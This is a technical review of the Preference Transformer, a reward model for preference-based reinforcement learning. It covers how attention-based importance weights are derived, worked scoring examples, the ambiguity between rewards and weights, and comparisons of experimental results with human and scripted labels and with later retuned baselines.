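Kim and colleagues' Preference Transformer drops both assumptions of the standard model. The reward at each step can depend on everything that has happened in the segment up to that point, and each reward has its own weight in the overall judgement. Kim and colleagues support the use of weights partly with evidence from an eye-tracking study of people playing video games. Players took longer to react, and moved their eyes more, at moments that could bring a large reward or penalty.

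For a segment $\sigma$ of $H$ steps, write $\sigma_{1:t}$ for its first $t$ steps. The model's score and its predicted preference are

$$S(\sigma)=\sum_{t=1}^{H} w_t(\sigma)\,\hat r_t(\sigma_{1:t}), \qquad P(\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\left(S(\sigma^2)-S(\sigma^1)\right)}$$

The reward $\hat r_t$ depends only on steps up to $t$, while the importance weight $w_t$ depends on the whole segment. A later event can therefore change how much an earlier reward counts, but not the reward itself. If every weight is 1 and each reward depends only on the current state and action, the formula becomes the standard sum of rewards.

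### From states and actions to rewards

The segments in the experiments are 100 steps long, or about three seconds of video. Linear maps turn each state and each action into a vector of 256 numbers, so a segment becomes 200 vectors, two for each step. Layer normalisation then puts these vectors on a common scale. The state and action of each step get the same learned position vector, which marks them as belonging to the same step.

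The 200 vectors then go through a causal transformer based on the GPT design, which OpenAI introduced for text in 2018. It has one layer with four heads, which are separate attention computations that run in parallel. Because the attention is causal, the output vector $x_t$ depends only on the first $t$ steps. *Beyond Simple Sum of Delayed Rewards* (Tang, Cai and colleagues, 2024) uses nearly the same network to learn from numerical scores instead of choices. It takes $x_t$ from the action's position, where the output can depend on both the state and the action of step $t$.

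Kim and colleagues designed the next part, which they call the preference attention layer. It turns each $x_t$ into a query $q_t$, a key $k_t$ and a value. The value is the reward $\hat r_t$, which is a single number instead of a vector and is subject to the same restriction as $x_t$.

### Importance weights as average attention

This second layer has one head and no causal mask, so its attention covers the whole segment. With the rewards as values, the output for step $i$ is an average of the rewards, weighted by the shares of attention $a_{it}$:

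$$z_i=\sum_{t=1}^{H} a_{it}\,\hat r_t, \qquad a_{it}=\frac{\exp\langle q_i,k_t\rangle}{\sum_{t'}\exp\langle q_i,k_{t'}\rangle}$$

The score of the segment is the plain average of the $H$ outputs. Changing the order of the two sums gives the importance weights:

$$S=\frac1H\sum_{i=1}^{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}a_{it}\,\hat r_t=\sum_{t=1}^{H}\left(\frac1H\sum_{i=1}^{H}a_{it}\right)\hat r_t=\sum_{t=1}^{H}w_t\,\hat r_t$$

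So $w_t$ is the average attention that step $t$ receives from all the steps of the segment, itself included.

In segment A, a robot walks well for two steps and falls on the third, with rewards of 1, 2 and −4. The attention shares below are invented, but each row adds up to 1, as required.

| | To step 1 (reward 1) | To step 2 (reward 2) | To step 3 (reward −4) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention from step 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.8 |
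| Attention from step 2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | −1.7 |
| Attention from step 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | −2.9 |
| Average | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | −1.8 |

The bottom row holds the importance weights and the score. One can check the score directly from the weights: $0.2\times1+0.2\times2+0.6\times(-4)=-1.8$.

The same table shows how the future affects the weights, even though every query and key comes from a vector computed without using later steps. If the segment had stopped before the fall, the third row and column would disappear, and the softmax would be taken over the remaining two steps. Their weights would be 0.46 and 0.54 instead of 0.2 each. Their rewards would still be 1 and 2, but the score would be about 1.5. A fall at the end therefore reduces the weight of the good walking before it, which a sum with fixed weights cannot do.

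### One comparison by hand

Suppose segment B is a dull but safe walk with a reward of 0.5 at every step. Its weights add up to 1, so its score is 0.5 however they are distributed. This is 2.3 higher than segment A's score, so the model gives a probability of $1/(1+e^{-2.3})\approx0.91$ that the judge chooses B.

If A's three weights were each one third, its score would be $(1+2-4)/3\approx-0.33$. The difference would be 0.83 and the probability about 0.70. The rewards are the same in both cases, so the extra confidence comes entirely from the weight on the fall.

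Given these rewards, the standard model adds them up without dividing, which gives −1 for A and 1.5 for B. The resulting probability is 0.92, which differs from both earlier figures. The difference between 0.70 and 0.92 comes only from scale.

### Weights that add up to one

Each row of attention adds up to 1 and $w_t$ averages over the rows, so a segment's weights also add up to 1. The Preference Transformer therefore scores a segment by a weighted average of its rewards, although Kim and colleagues call it a weighted sum. This also makes the standard model a special case of their architecture only up to scale. Their general formula allows every weight to be 1, but the attention layer can't produce such weights for a segment of more than one step. The closest it can get is $1/H$ for each step, when all the query–key products are equal. The network then has to make every reward $H$ times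 larger to match the standard model's predictions.

Averaging instead of summing makes no difference to the preferences that the model can represent as long as all segments have 100 steps. If segments differed in length and rewards were positive, a sum would give the longer of two equally pleasant clips a higher score, while an average would score them the same. Tang and colleagues avoid the change of scale by summing the outputs of the attention layer. Their weights add up to the number of steps, so the mean weight is 1.

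Reusing a component from one design in the other can also cause problems, because their scores differ in scale. *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which reimplements both designs, gives its standard reward network a final layer that keeps every reward between 0 and 1. The summed rewards of two 100-step segments can still differ by up to 100. With the same layer on the Preference Transformer, no two scores could differ by more than 1, so the model could never predict a preference with a probability above 73%, however obvious the choice.

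### What a single label changes

Training uses the standard cross-entropy loss, but a label's effect on each reward in a segment is now proportional to that reward's weight instead of equal for all. If the judge surprisingly chose A over B, the slopes of the loss with respect to A's rewards would be −0.18, −0.18 and −0.55, so training would correct the reward for the fall three times as strongly as the other two.

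The label also changes the attention. Raising the product of query $i$ and key $t$ changes the score at the rate

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial\langle q_i,k_t\rangle}=\frac{1}{H}\,a_{it}\left(\hat r_t-z_i\right)$$

which is positive if the reward at $t$ is above the average $z_i$ and negative if it is below. In a segment that the judge preferred, training therefore moves attention towards the steps with the highest rewards. In a rejected segment, it moves attention towards the lowest. If the judge chose B, as the model expects, the fall in A would gain even more weight, and with more weight it would receive a larger share of the next correction to the rewards.

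This feedback may help with credit assignment. If falls appear mainly in rejected clips, both their rewards and their weights will come to reflect that. But the same process would also concentrate the weights on a moment that got a low reward by chance, which is likely to happen with a few hundred labels.

The network is small and trains quickly. With 1,000 human labels from a maze task, Kim and colleagues trained it in less than ten minutes on one graphics card, compared with about an hour to train the agent afterwards. Training runs for 10,000 updates on batches of 256 queries, so with 1,000 labels, each label is used about 2,560 times. Dropout, which randomly switches off a tenth of the signals during training, and a slight penalty on large parameters are meant to limit memorisation. Kim and colleagues report that more layers and more updates can improve the results, and that they kept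 the network small for speed. They used three layers and eight heads to teach a one-legged robot to do two backflips in one jump.

Verma and Metcalf object that a transformer makes the reward more complex than in earlier work and ties the reward model to one architecture. The complexity adds little computing time at this size. The concern is that a more flexible model can fit the same few labels in more ways.

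### Labelling the agent's experience

Once the network is trained, the agent needs a reward for every step of its recorded behaviour. An episode can be much longer than 100 steps, but the network has only learned position vectors for the first 100, so Kim and colleagues use a sliding window. For step $t$, they feed in the last 100 state-action pairs, from $t-99$ to $t$, and take the reward at the final position. For the next step, they move the window forward by one and run the network again.

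The agent's training does not use the importance weights. The agent receives $\hat r_t$, and ordinary reinforcement learning adds up these rewards with equal weight, apart from the usual discount. Whether the agent can also observe the history on which its rewards depend is a separate problem. Before training the agent, Kim and colleagues rescale the rewards to make learning more stable, using the returns of the best and worst trajectories in the dataset and the maximum episode length. Some rescaling makes sense for a model that scores by averages, because a difference of 2.3 between two average scores corresponds, with equal weights, to a difference of 230 between two sums over 100 steps.

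The sliding window also changes which of the network's outputs matter. During training, each label affects the rewards at all 100 positions, and almost all of those rewards draw on fewer than 100 steps of history. When the trained network assigns rewards for the agent, nearly every reward comes from position 100, with a full window of history. The same linear map produces the rewards at all positions, so what the network learns at one position partly carries over to the others. But if the weights tend to be low at the end of a segment, the labels give little direct guidance on the rewards that the agent later receives.

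### What the agent loses with the weights

Without the weights, the learned rewards can rank segments differently from the model that produced them. Suppose a segment C has rewards 3, 3 and −4, with the same weights as A. Its score is −1.2, against 0.5 for B, so the model predicts that a judge will prefer B with a probability of about 0.85. But the agent receives only the rewards, which add up to 2 for C and 1.5 for B. An agent that maximises its return will therefore choose C, even though C includes a fall.

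The model's accuracy on held-out labels doesn't reveal this, because it measures predictions made with the weights. In the standard model, those labels test the same sum that the agent maximises (leaving aside the discount). In the Preference Transformer they test a weighted average, while the agent maximises an unweighted sum. For C and B, the model could predict the judge's choice correctly and still reward the agent for the wrong behaviour.

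There are practical reasons for leaving the weights out. A step's weight depends on the segment it appears in. A step in the middle of a long episode falls within 100 different windows and may have a different weight in each. Most of these weights also depend on later steps, so an agent learning by trial and error couldn't have them in time. With recorded data, the later steps are available, and one could average a step's weight over all its windows and multiply its reward by the result. Kim and colleagues leave the use of the weights to future work, suggesting that they could help to choose more informative queries and to stabilise the agent's learning by weighting its updates.

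*PAWS* makes a more general objection and cites the Preference Transformer as an example. Preference-based methods train a network on whole segments but then query it about single steps, so the queries differ in distribution from the training data. In experiments with its own networks, predictions were substantially better when the queries were segments, as in training. The standard model has this problem too, but it only moves from a segment's total reward to the rewards for single steps, whereas the Preference Transformer also drops the weights that made those rewards add up to the right total.

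Dropping the weights changes little if they are nearly equal. But if the network represents a fall as serious by giving it a large weight and only a mildly negative reward, the agent will learn that falls are minor.

### Can labels tell a large reward from a large weight?

A judge's choice depends, according to the model, only on the score of each segment. The score contains the weights and rewards only as products, so a small reward with a large weight can do the same work as a large reward with a small weight. Here are four ways to arrive at A's score of −1.8:

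| Weights | Rewards | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 1, 2, −2.625 | −1.8 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 1, 2, −4 | −1.8 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.6, 1.2, −7.2 | −1.8 |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 1, 2, −15 | −1.8 |

All four give B a probability of 0.91, so a label on this pair can't distinguish between them. But the agent receives only the rewards, which differ a lot. If a shortcut brought 5 extra points of reward but caused one fall, an agent with either of the first two sets of rewards would take it, and an agent with either of the others would not. Skalse and colleagues point out that ambiguity in a reward is harmless if all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same outcome, but here they lead to different ones.

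Unlimited comparisons of segments of every length, which Skalse and colleagues proved sufficient for the standard model, would not be enough for a weighted average. In a segment of one step, the only weight is 1, so comparing single steps fixes the first reward (up to a constant that one could add to every reward without changing any prediction). Suppose it is 1. Adding a second step gives a score of

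$$S=(1-w)\times 1+w\,\hat r_2$$

and comparisons can fix $S$, say at 1.5, but nothing more. A second reward of 2 with a weight of 0.5 fits, and so does a second reward of 6 with a weight of 0.1. Even unlimited data would show only that the second reward is above 1.5. Comparisons of longer segments don't help either, because each added step brings a new reward and a new set of weights, but only one new score.

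In practice the ambiguity is somewhat smaller, because one network has to produce the rewards and weights for all segments. If two segments begin identically and then diverge, their early rewards must be the same, and only the weights can differ. But recordings of robots rarely contain exact repetitions, and the network is flexible enough to give similar beginnings different rewards.

Another difficulty is that the reward at the last step depends on the whole segment, so it can determine the segment's score by itself. The network could keep equal weights, set the first 99 rewards to zero and make $\hat r_{100}$ a hundred times the score, and its predictions would be just as good. But the agent's rewards also come from the last position, so at every step the agent would receive a score for the past 100 steps instead of a reward for the current one. A single fall could then keep lowering the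 reward for three seconds, however well the robot recovered.

The importance weights don't extend the range of preferences that the model can express, because a reward that depends on history can reproduce any score with equal weights, given a large enough network. If the weights improve the results, it must be because they make a good solution easier to find with few labels. Experiments are needed to test whether they do.

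Kim and colleagues present evidence that the weights are meaningful. They plotted rewards and weights for two segments from a maze in which a four-legged robot has to reach a goal. The weight spiked when the robot turned right towards the goal in the successful segment, and it spiked when the robot flipped over in the failed one. The rewards instead rose as the robot approached the goal and fell when it flipped. Their project page has videos in which a coloured border brightens as the weight rises, and the bright moments look like the ones a person would pick out.

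These examples show that the network can pick out events that matter for the task. They are weaker evidence about what influenced the judges, who were never asked which moments had decided their choices. The training rule also tends to produce a spike in attention at a flip, because it moves attention in rejected segments towards the lowest rewards. It would do so even if the judges had added up the value of each moment and given flips a very low value.

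Testing the learned weights requires data with known true weights, and Tang and colleagues came close to this. They trained their network on a simulated four-legged robot that received one numerical score for every 25 steps, computed from hidden step rewards in one of two ways. When the score was the plain sum of those rewards, the learned weights stayed close to 1. When it was a weighted sum that strongly favoured the highest rewards, the learned weights peaked at nearly the same steps as the true rewards.

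This is evidence against the suspicion that such a network will always produce false spikes. But the test was favourable, since the second score has the same form as the network's own output, with weights that add up to the number of steps. The labels were also numbers, so a network that gives one moment too much weight will have a larger error. A choice between two clips provides no such check, because once the preferred clip has the higher score, widening the gap only lowers the loss on that query.

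*Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* likewise argues that attention weights learned only from labels on whole segments are hard to interpret. It instead fixes the weights before training. The more closely a step resembles one in an expert's demonstration, the more weight it gets, and a softmax again makes the weights add up to 1. The network then has only the rewards to learn, so it can't offset a change in the weights with a change in the rewards. But a step can matter to a judge without resembling anything an expert does. An expert's demonstration of walking contains no falls, so this rule would give a fall less weight than the ordinary steps around it, even if the judge rejected the clip because of the fall.

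## The first tests on human labels, 2023

Kim and colleagues compared the Preference Transformer with two simpler reward models, training all three on the same human labels. One was the standard Markovian network, with two layers of 256 units. The other was the recurrent network that had performed best in Early and colleagues' work, an LSTM with a skip connection, now trained on choices instead of returns. Both simpler models add up their rewards with equal weight. The transformer therefore differs from the recurrent model in both its network and its importance weights. Kim and colleagues did not test a transformer with equal weights, so the scores can't show how much the importance weights contribute.

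### Tasks, labels and training

The tests used twelve offline datasets in three groups. In AntMaze, a simulated four-legged robot must walk through a medium or large maze to a goal, and the task reward is zero except close to the goal. In the recordings, the robot heads either for a few hand-picked goals ("play") or from random starting points to random goals ("diverse").

In the locomotion tasks, a one-legged hopper or a two-legged walker has to move forward without wasting energy. The "medium-replay" datasets contain the accumulated experience of a partly trained agent, and the "medium-expert" datasets mix mediocre and expert behaviour equally. In Robosuite, a robot arm has to lift a cube or put a can in a bin, and the recordings come from either one skilled human operator or six of varying skill.

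Kim and colleagues did the labelling themselves because they thought crowdsourced labels might be noisy. They drew pairs of three-second clips at random and labelled between 100 and 1,000 pairs per dataset, with a neutral option for close cases. They reported that most datasets took no more than ten minutes to label. That is hard to reconcile with a dataset of 500 pairs, which would leave 1.2 seconds for each pair.

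The written instructions gave some faults more weight than raw progress. Judges had to mark down an ant that had fallen or was moving away from the goal, even if it was nearer to the goal than the other ant. They also had to mark down a walker that slipped or used only one leg. Most of these faults show up in the robot's posture and velocity at a single moment, so a Markovian reward could penalise them. But judges also had to mark down wandering, which is visible only over time.

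Agents then learned from the rewards by implicit Q-learning (IQL), an offline algorithm that estimates the value only of actions in the recordings, then imitates the better ones. The agents received only the current state, even when their rewards depended on history. Kim and colleagues trained each combination with eight random seeds and measured the agents by the task reward, scaled so that a random agent scores 0 and an expert 100. For Robosuite, they used the percentage of successful attempts.

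### Scores with human labels

The table gives the mean score over eight runs, followed by the standard deviation.

| Dataset | Labels | Markovian | Recurrent | Transformer | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze, play | 100 | 31.1 ± 17.0 | 62.9 ± 6.0 | 70.1 ± 3.8 | 73.9 ± 4.5 |
| Medium maze, diverse | 100 | 19.4 ± 9.2 | 20.1 ± 17.1 | 65.3 ± 3.6 | 68.1 ± 10.2 |
| Large maze, play | 1,000 | 24.3 ± 14.0 | 14.1 ± 3.6 | 42.4 ± 10.0 | 48.8 ± 4.4 |
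| Large maze, diverse | 1,000 | 5.9 ± 6.9 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 19.6 ± 3.7 | 44.4 ± 4.5 |
| *AntMaze average* | | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 | 58.8 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 500 | 11.6 ± 30.3 | 57.9 ± 40.6 | 84.5 ± 4.1 | 83.1 ± 15.8 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 100 | 57.8 ± 23.7 | 38.6 ± 35.6 | 69.0 ± 33.9 | 73.6 ± 41.5 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 500 | 72.1 ± 2.0 | 77.0 ± 3.0 | 71.3 ± 10.3 | 73.1 ± 8.1 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 100 | 108.3 ± 3.9 | 110.4 ± 0.9 | 110.1 ± 0.2 | 107.8 ± 2.0 |
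| *Locomotion average* | | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 | 84.4 |
| Cube, one operator | 100 | 84.8 ± 6.2 | 91.5 ± 5.4 | 91.8 ± 5.9 | 96.8 ± 1.8 |
| Cube, six operators | 500 | 91.0 ± 4.0 | 90.8 ± 5.8 | 86.8 ± 6.0 | 86.8 ± 2.8 |
| Can, one operator | 100 | 68.0 ± 9.1 | 62.0 ± 10.9 | 69.7 ± 5.9 | 74.5 ± 6.8 |
| Can, six operators | 500 | 47.5 ± 3.5 | 30.5 ± 8.7 | 50.5 ± 6.5 | 56.3 ± 8.8 |
| *Robosuite average* | | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 | 78.6 |

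The transformer had the highest average score of the three learned rewards in every group. In AntMaze, it beat the standard model by a large margin on all four datasets, and in the medium maze it came within four points of agents trained on the task reward. It did poorly only in the large maze with diverse recordings, where it scored less than half as much as those agents. The recurrent model nearly matched the transformer on one dataset and failed completely on another.

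The transformer also had a clear lead over the standard model in the locomotion averages, 83.7 to 62.4, but about 86% of that difference comes from a single dataset, the hopper's medium-replay recordings. The standard model averaged 11.6 there, with a standard deviation of 30.3, which is almost exactly what would result if one run in eight scored about 90 and the other seven scored almost nothing. If that is what happened, a Markovian reward can work on this task, but training usually failed to find one. Later researchers repeated the comparison with a retuned Markovian model.

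On the hopper's medium-expert data, the transformer led the standard model by 11 points, less than the standard error of the difference (about 15). The recurrent model scored higher than the transformer on both walker datasets. Both simpler models also beat the transformer at lifting the cube with recordings from six operators. On the other three Robosuite datasets, the transformer led the better of the two simpler models by three points or less.

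All eight runs for a dataset used the same labels, so the deviations include variation from training but not from the choice of pairs to label. That choice could matter a lot with only 100 queries.

### Which datasets put the rewards to the test

The agents' high scores may come more from good recordings of behaviour than from good learned rewards. Kim and colleagues did not check this by training agents on a constant reward, but other researchers did so on some of the same datasets.

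Li and colleagues trained agents with IQL on the walker's medium-expert recordings and set every reward to zero. These agents stayed upright for 989 of 1,000 steps on average, about as long as agents trained on the true reward. Staying upright is only part of the task, but this finding helps to explain why all the learned rewards led to scores near 110 on this dataset. Shin and colleagues used another offline algorithm on the hopper's medium-expert recordings and lost only about 1% of the score when they replaced the reward with a constant. The results with learned rewards on the hopper dataset, already uncertain because of the large deviations, are therefore even less informative about the rewards.

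Li and colleagues found that wrong rewards generally did more damage on medium-replay datasets, because these contain many different ways of staying upright. On such data, the walker scored 72.1 with the standard model's reward and 73.1 with the task reward, which is therefore better evidence that the model had learned a usable reward from human choices. For the hopper, the standard model's near-zero runs show directly that a bad reward could make an agent fail.

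In the diverse maze datasets, the recorded ants head for goals all over the maze, so an agent can't learn where to go by imitating them. The quality of the reward probably matters most in these datasets, and the transformer has a very large lead on the medium maze's diverse data. The evidence that the transformer learned better rewards from human labels comes mainly from AntMaze and one hopper dataset.

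### Blind comparisons of trained agents

Kim and colleagues also watched agents trained on different rewards in the four AntMaze tasks and chose the better run in each pair. The 40 trials covered agents from all eight seeds. They did not know which reward had produced which run, and they skipped pairs in which both agents failed equally. They preferred agents trained on the transformer's reward to those trained on the reward from either simpler model.

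These comparisons add little independent evidence about the rewards, though they could have revealed that an agent reached the goal in a way that people dislike. An AntMaze score is already the percentage of attempts that reach the goal. Given the scores in the table, a judge who picked the ant that reached the goal whenever only one did, and skipped all other pairs, would choose the transformer's agent about four times as often as the standard model's. The judges were also the people who had labelled the training data, so their approval doesn't show that anyone else would prefer these agents.

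### The double backflip

The one-legged hopper's double backflip has no ready-made task reward. Here the agent learned online, by acting in the simulator rather than from recordings. It first explored for 10,000 steps without human input. Then, every 10,000 steps, Kim and colleagues answered 100 queries about its behaviour, retrained the reward model and let the agent continue. After three rounds and 300 queries, the agent could do two backflips in one jump.

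They argue that this requires a non-Markovian reward, because the reward has to depend on the number of rotations. Their paper reports that an agent with a Markovian reward failed to learn the trick, but their project page describes that agent as struggling to land. If it turned over in the air but landed badly, counting rotations was probably not its main difficulty. A Markovian reward for height and fast backward spin could also encourage an agent to rotate as many times as it can in a jump.

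Kim and colleagues add that both reward models learned from the same 300 queries. Online methods normally collect labels on an agent's own latest behaviour, so if the pairs were identical, at least one of the two agents must have learned from comparisons of another agent's attempts. The demonstration shows that an agent can learn an unusual skill from the transformer's rewards with few labels, but it is much weaker as a comparison between models because they give no scores for it.

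### What the weight plots add

The weight plots that show spikes at a turn and a flip cover only two segments. Kim and colleagues don't report how often spikes coincide with such events in other segments, or whether the same spikes appear after retraining with another seed.

The labelling instructions provide some outside evidence for one of the spikes. Judges were told to mark down fallen ants, so a high weight on a flip matches something they were trying to take into account. The instructions don't mention right turns, which may have influenced the choices or may just have been common in the clips that the judges preferred.

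The plots of rewards also don't show that the model needed history. The rewards followed the ant's posture and its distance from the goal, which are both part of the current state, so a standard network could produce a similar curve. Kim and colleagues didn't plot one for comparison. To test whether a highlighted moment mattered to the judges, one could remove it from the clip and see whether they change their minds.

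### The same comparison with scripted labels

Kim and colleagues repeated the whole experiment with a scripted teacher. The table gives the scores with scripted labels, followed in brackets by those with human labels.

| Dataset | Markovian | Recurrent | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze, play | 64.8 (31.1) | 66.1 (62.9) | 66.1 (70.1) |
| Medium maze, diverse | 4.3 (19.4) | 67.0 (20.1) | 68.1 (65.3) |
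| Large maze, play | 21.0 (24.3) | 10.8 (14.1) | 23.1 (42.4) |
| Large maze, diverse | 15.8 (5.9) | 12.0 (0.0) | 44.5 (19.6) |
| *AntMaze average* | 26.3 (20.2) | 39.0 (24.3) | 50.0 (49.4) |
| *Locomotion average* | 79.6 (62.4) | 85.6 (71.0) | 80.1 (83.7) |
| *Robosuite average* | 77.3 (72.8) | 73.4 (68.7) | 77.6 (74.7) |

One entry may be a copying error. For the medium maze with play recordings, Kim and colleagues give the same mean and deviation for the recurrent model and the transformer, but the average they report, 50.0, would better fit a transformer score of about 64. With either score, all three models are close on that dataset.

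On AntMaze, the transformer beats the standard model by 29.2 points with human labels and by 23.7 points with scripted labels. Scripted labels fit the standard model's assumptions by construction, so the way people judge sequences can't explain the 23.7-point lead. The 5.5-point difference isn't an exact measure of the effect of human judgement, because the two sets of labels differ in other ways too. But the scripted comparison makes the AntMaze result with human labels much weaker evidence for memory in human judgement than it would seem alone.

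Nearly all of the transformer's lead with scripted labels came from the two diverse datasets. On the play datasets, the standard model was within about two points of the transformer in both mazes.

It isn't entirely clear which reward the teacher used in AntMaze. Kim and colleagues describe the task reward as zero away from the goal, which would give a teacher no reason to prefer either of two ants that are both far from it. But in one of their examples, the teacher prefers an ant because it is closer to the goal. The teacher may therefore have used a reward based on distance, which would also be Markovian.

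### Why the transformer might do better on summed rewards

Kim and colleagues expect that the transformer uses the history to produce a better-shaped reward. A shaped reward guides the agent before it reaches the goal, which helps in a maze where the task reward is almost always zero. They also point out that the transformer can learn to ignore the history. This explains why the transformer need not do worse on scripted labels, but not why it does better.

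The scores are consistent with better shaping. With diverse recordings and scripted labels, agents trained on the transformer's reward did as well as agents trained on the task reward in both mazes, and on the hopper's medium-replay data they scored higher, 94.2 to 83.1. But the ant's position is part of the state, so a standard network could also learn a reward that rises on the way to the goal. Kim and colleagues don't show what the history adds to the shaping.

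A simpler possibility is that the transformer smooths out errors in the reward. A standard network can give many single steps the wrong reward and still rank clips correctly, because the errors partly cancel when it adds up 100 rewards. But the agent receives those errors one at a time. The transformer bases each reward on the last 100 steps, so some errors may cancel before the reward reaches the agent. This would help with any labels, whether or not the judge has a memory.

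Differences in training could also have contributed. Kim and colleagues trained the transformer with dropout, a parameter penalty and a changing learning rate, which can limit overfitting to 100 labels. They describe none of these for the standard network.

Another possible explanation is the overall level of the rewards. The labels don't determine this level, but it can affect how much an agent gains by reaching the goal sooner. Kim and colleagues' formula for rescaling the learned rewards subtracts the return of a whole trajectory from the reward for a single step. This is probably a misprint, and it leaves unclear how they set the level for each model.

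The recurrent model offers a partial test of these explanations. In the medium maze with diverse recordings, it scored 67.0, almost as much as the transformer and far above the standard model's 4.3. The recurrent model has no importance weights, so both sequence models must have had some other advantage over the standard network there. In the large maze with diverse recordings, the recurrent model scored only 12.0, below the standard model, so reading the sequence is not enough by itself. Kim and colleagues did not train a larger Markovian network or average a standard network's rewards over the last 100 steps, either of which would help to separate the explanations.

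On locomotion with scripted labels, the recurrent model averages 85.6, the transformer 80.1 and the standard model 79.6. The transformer's average is lowered by one bad result, 39.1 ± 29.3 on the hopper's medium-expert data, where the standard model scored 80.0 and the recurrent model 86.0. On Robosuite, the transformer and the standard model are practically equal.

### Why the simpler models lost more with human labels

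With human labels, the averages of both simpler models fall in all three groups, while the transformer's barely change. This fits the idea that people judge in a way only the transformer can represent, and it is better evidence for it than the human scores alone.

Scores on some individual datasets changed more than the averages suggest. Switching from scripted to human labels raised the transformer's score by 19 points in the large maze with play recordings and lowered it by 25 points with diverse recordings. In locomotion, the standard model's drop of 17 points comes entirely from the hopper, where its score on the medium-replay data fell from 62.8 to 11.6. Its average over the two walker datasets rose slightly.

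Human labels are also less consistent than scripted ones, which never contain mistakes. This noise would affect a model less if it overfits less, even if people judged clips by a plain sum of rewards. How much the transformer's results vary with the kind of label also depends on the offline algorithm. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) uses the Preference Transformer as a baseline. With IQL, the transformer's results were similar for both kinds of labels, but with conservative Q-learning, another offline algorithm, they were much worse with scripted labels than with human ones.

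### Where people and the scripted teacher disagree

Kim and colleagues found quite high disagreement between their own labels and the scripted ones on all tasks. They attribute this to the scripted teacher missing the context of the behaviour. In one pair of clips, the teacher chose the one where the ant was closer to the goal, while the human judge chose the other because the first ant had flipped over. Other examples involve an ant's direction of movement and a walker falling down.

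These cases show that the task reward leaves out things that people care about. They don't show that people's judgements depend on history, since a flip, a fall or a wrong direction is visible in the current state. A Markovian reward with a penalty for lying upside down would give the same preference as the human judge. The disagreement also affects the main results, because agents are scored by the task reward. An agent that followed the judges' preferences perfectly could lose points, particularly in locomotion. Kim and colleagues defend the measure on the grounds that the judges were experts in these tasks.

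In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) used a larger group of judges to measure the disagreement between human and scripted labels. For each pair of clips of a simulated walker, 50 people voted on which was the better example of standing, walking or running. In the first round of labelling, the majority label matched the scripted label on 71% of pairs for standing, 75% for walking and 58% for running. Part of the mismatch came from ties, which the crowd often gave but the scripted teacher never did.

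Low agreement did not necessarily lead to a difference in performance. Running had the lowest agreement, but after the first round its agents performed almost equally well with either kind of label. With crowd labels they reached 101% of the return of an agent trained on the task reward, and with scripted labels they reached 96%. Crowd labels also gave better results for standing and walking at this stage. After the last round, agents trained on crowd labels did worse than those trained on scripted labels in all three tasks, reaching 61% for standing, against 96% with scripted labels. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that people found it harder to guide the agent once its behaviour was close to the target.

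Their reward model was Markovian and added up its rewards with equal weight. Its early success with human labels suggests that learning from people does not inevitably make simpler models perform worse, as they did in the tests by Kim and colleagues. But a majority of 50 votes is a more reliable label than one person's choice, and the walker started from random movements, when even a rough preference for staying upright is useful.

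## Retests with tuned simpler models and crowdsourced labels, 2023–2024

The Preference Transformer beat simpler models in Kim and colleagues' tests, but its lead is less convincing because their Markovian network looked weak. On one hopper dataset, that network seems to have failed in seven of eight runs. Other groups soon trained stronger Markovian networks, first on the same human labels and then on new labels from about 100 paid workers. With implicit Q-learning (IQL), the algorithm Kim and colleagues used to train their agents, the transformer's overall lead mostly disappeared. With other algorithms it often came back, so it is harder to tell what the original lead reflected.

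### Reading the reward off a value function

Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, wanted to get rid of the reward network altogether. An offline agent already trains a network called a Q-function, which estimates the value $Q(s,a)$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on. This value is the immediate reward plus the discounted value $V$ of the next state $s'$, so one can solve for the reward:

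$$r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$$

With a discount factor of 0.99, a normal walking step that has a Q-value of 10 and leads to a state worth 9.5 has an implied reward of $10-0.99\times9.5\approx0.6$. A stumble that has a Q-value of 4 and leads to a state worth 6 has an implied reward of about −1.9. Inverse preference learning puts these rewards into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts Q until the formula fits the judges' choices, while the usual IQL update keeps $V$ close to the Q-values of the better actions in the recordings.

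The labels don't determine the overall level of the rewards, so Q could keep growing during training. Hejna and Sadigh therefore add a penalty on the square of each implied reward, which keeps the rewards near zero. Without the penalty, the hopper's score on the medium-replay data fell from 73.6 to 10.4.

The implied reward depends only on the current state and action, so this method is Markovian, like the standard model. Its agents averaged 79.2 over eight tasks with the human labels that Kim and colleagues had collected, the same average as the transformer's published scores on those tasks.

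Hejna and Sadigh count 2.94 million parameters for the complete system with the transformer, 348,000 with a Markovian reward network and 279,000 for their own method. All three totals include the agent's networks, which are the only networks in their method. Subtracting 279,000 from the other two totals leaves about 2.66 million parameters for the transformer and 70,000 for the Markovian reward network, so the transformer is about 38 times as large.

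### A stronger Markovian network on the same labels

For a fair comparison, Hejna and Sadigh also trained their own standard reward network. It had the same size (two layers of 256 units) and learning rate as the one Kim and colleagues used, but performed far better. Hejna and Sadigh attributed this to careful tuning and data augmentation. They trained on a random 64-step stretch of each 100-step segment and kept the label for the whole segment.

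A clip's label may not fit a stretch taken from it. If a hopper falls at step 90, fewer than a third of the possible stretches include the fall, and the rest train the network to rate good hopping as the worse choice. However, the network trains on many stretches for each label, which makes it harder to memorise a few hundred clips.

The table shows the retuned network's mean score over five runs, with its standard deviation, and compares it with the 2023 scores.

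| Dataset | Retuned Markovian | Change from 2023 Markovian | Lead over 2023 transformer | Inverse preference learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-replay | 70.2 ± 35.0 | +58.6 | −14.3 | 73.6 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 103.0 ± 5.6 | +45.3 | +34.0 | 74.5 |
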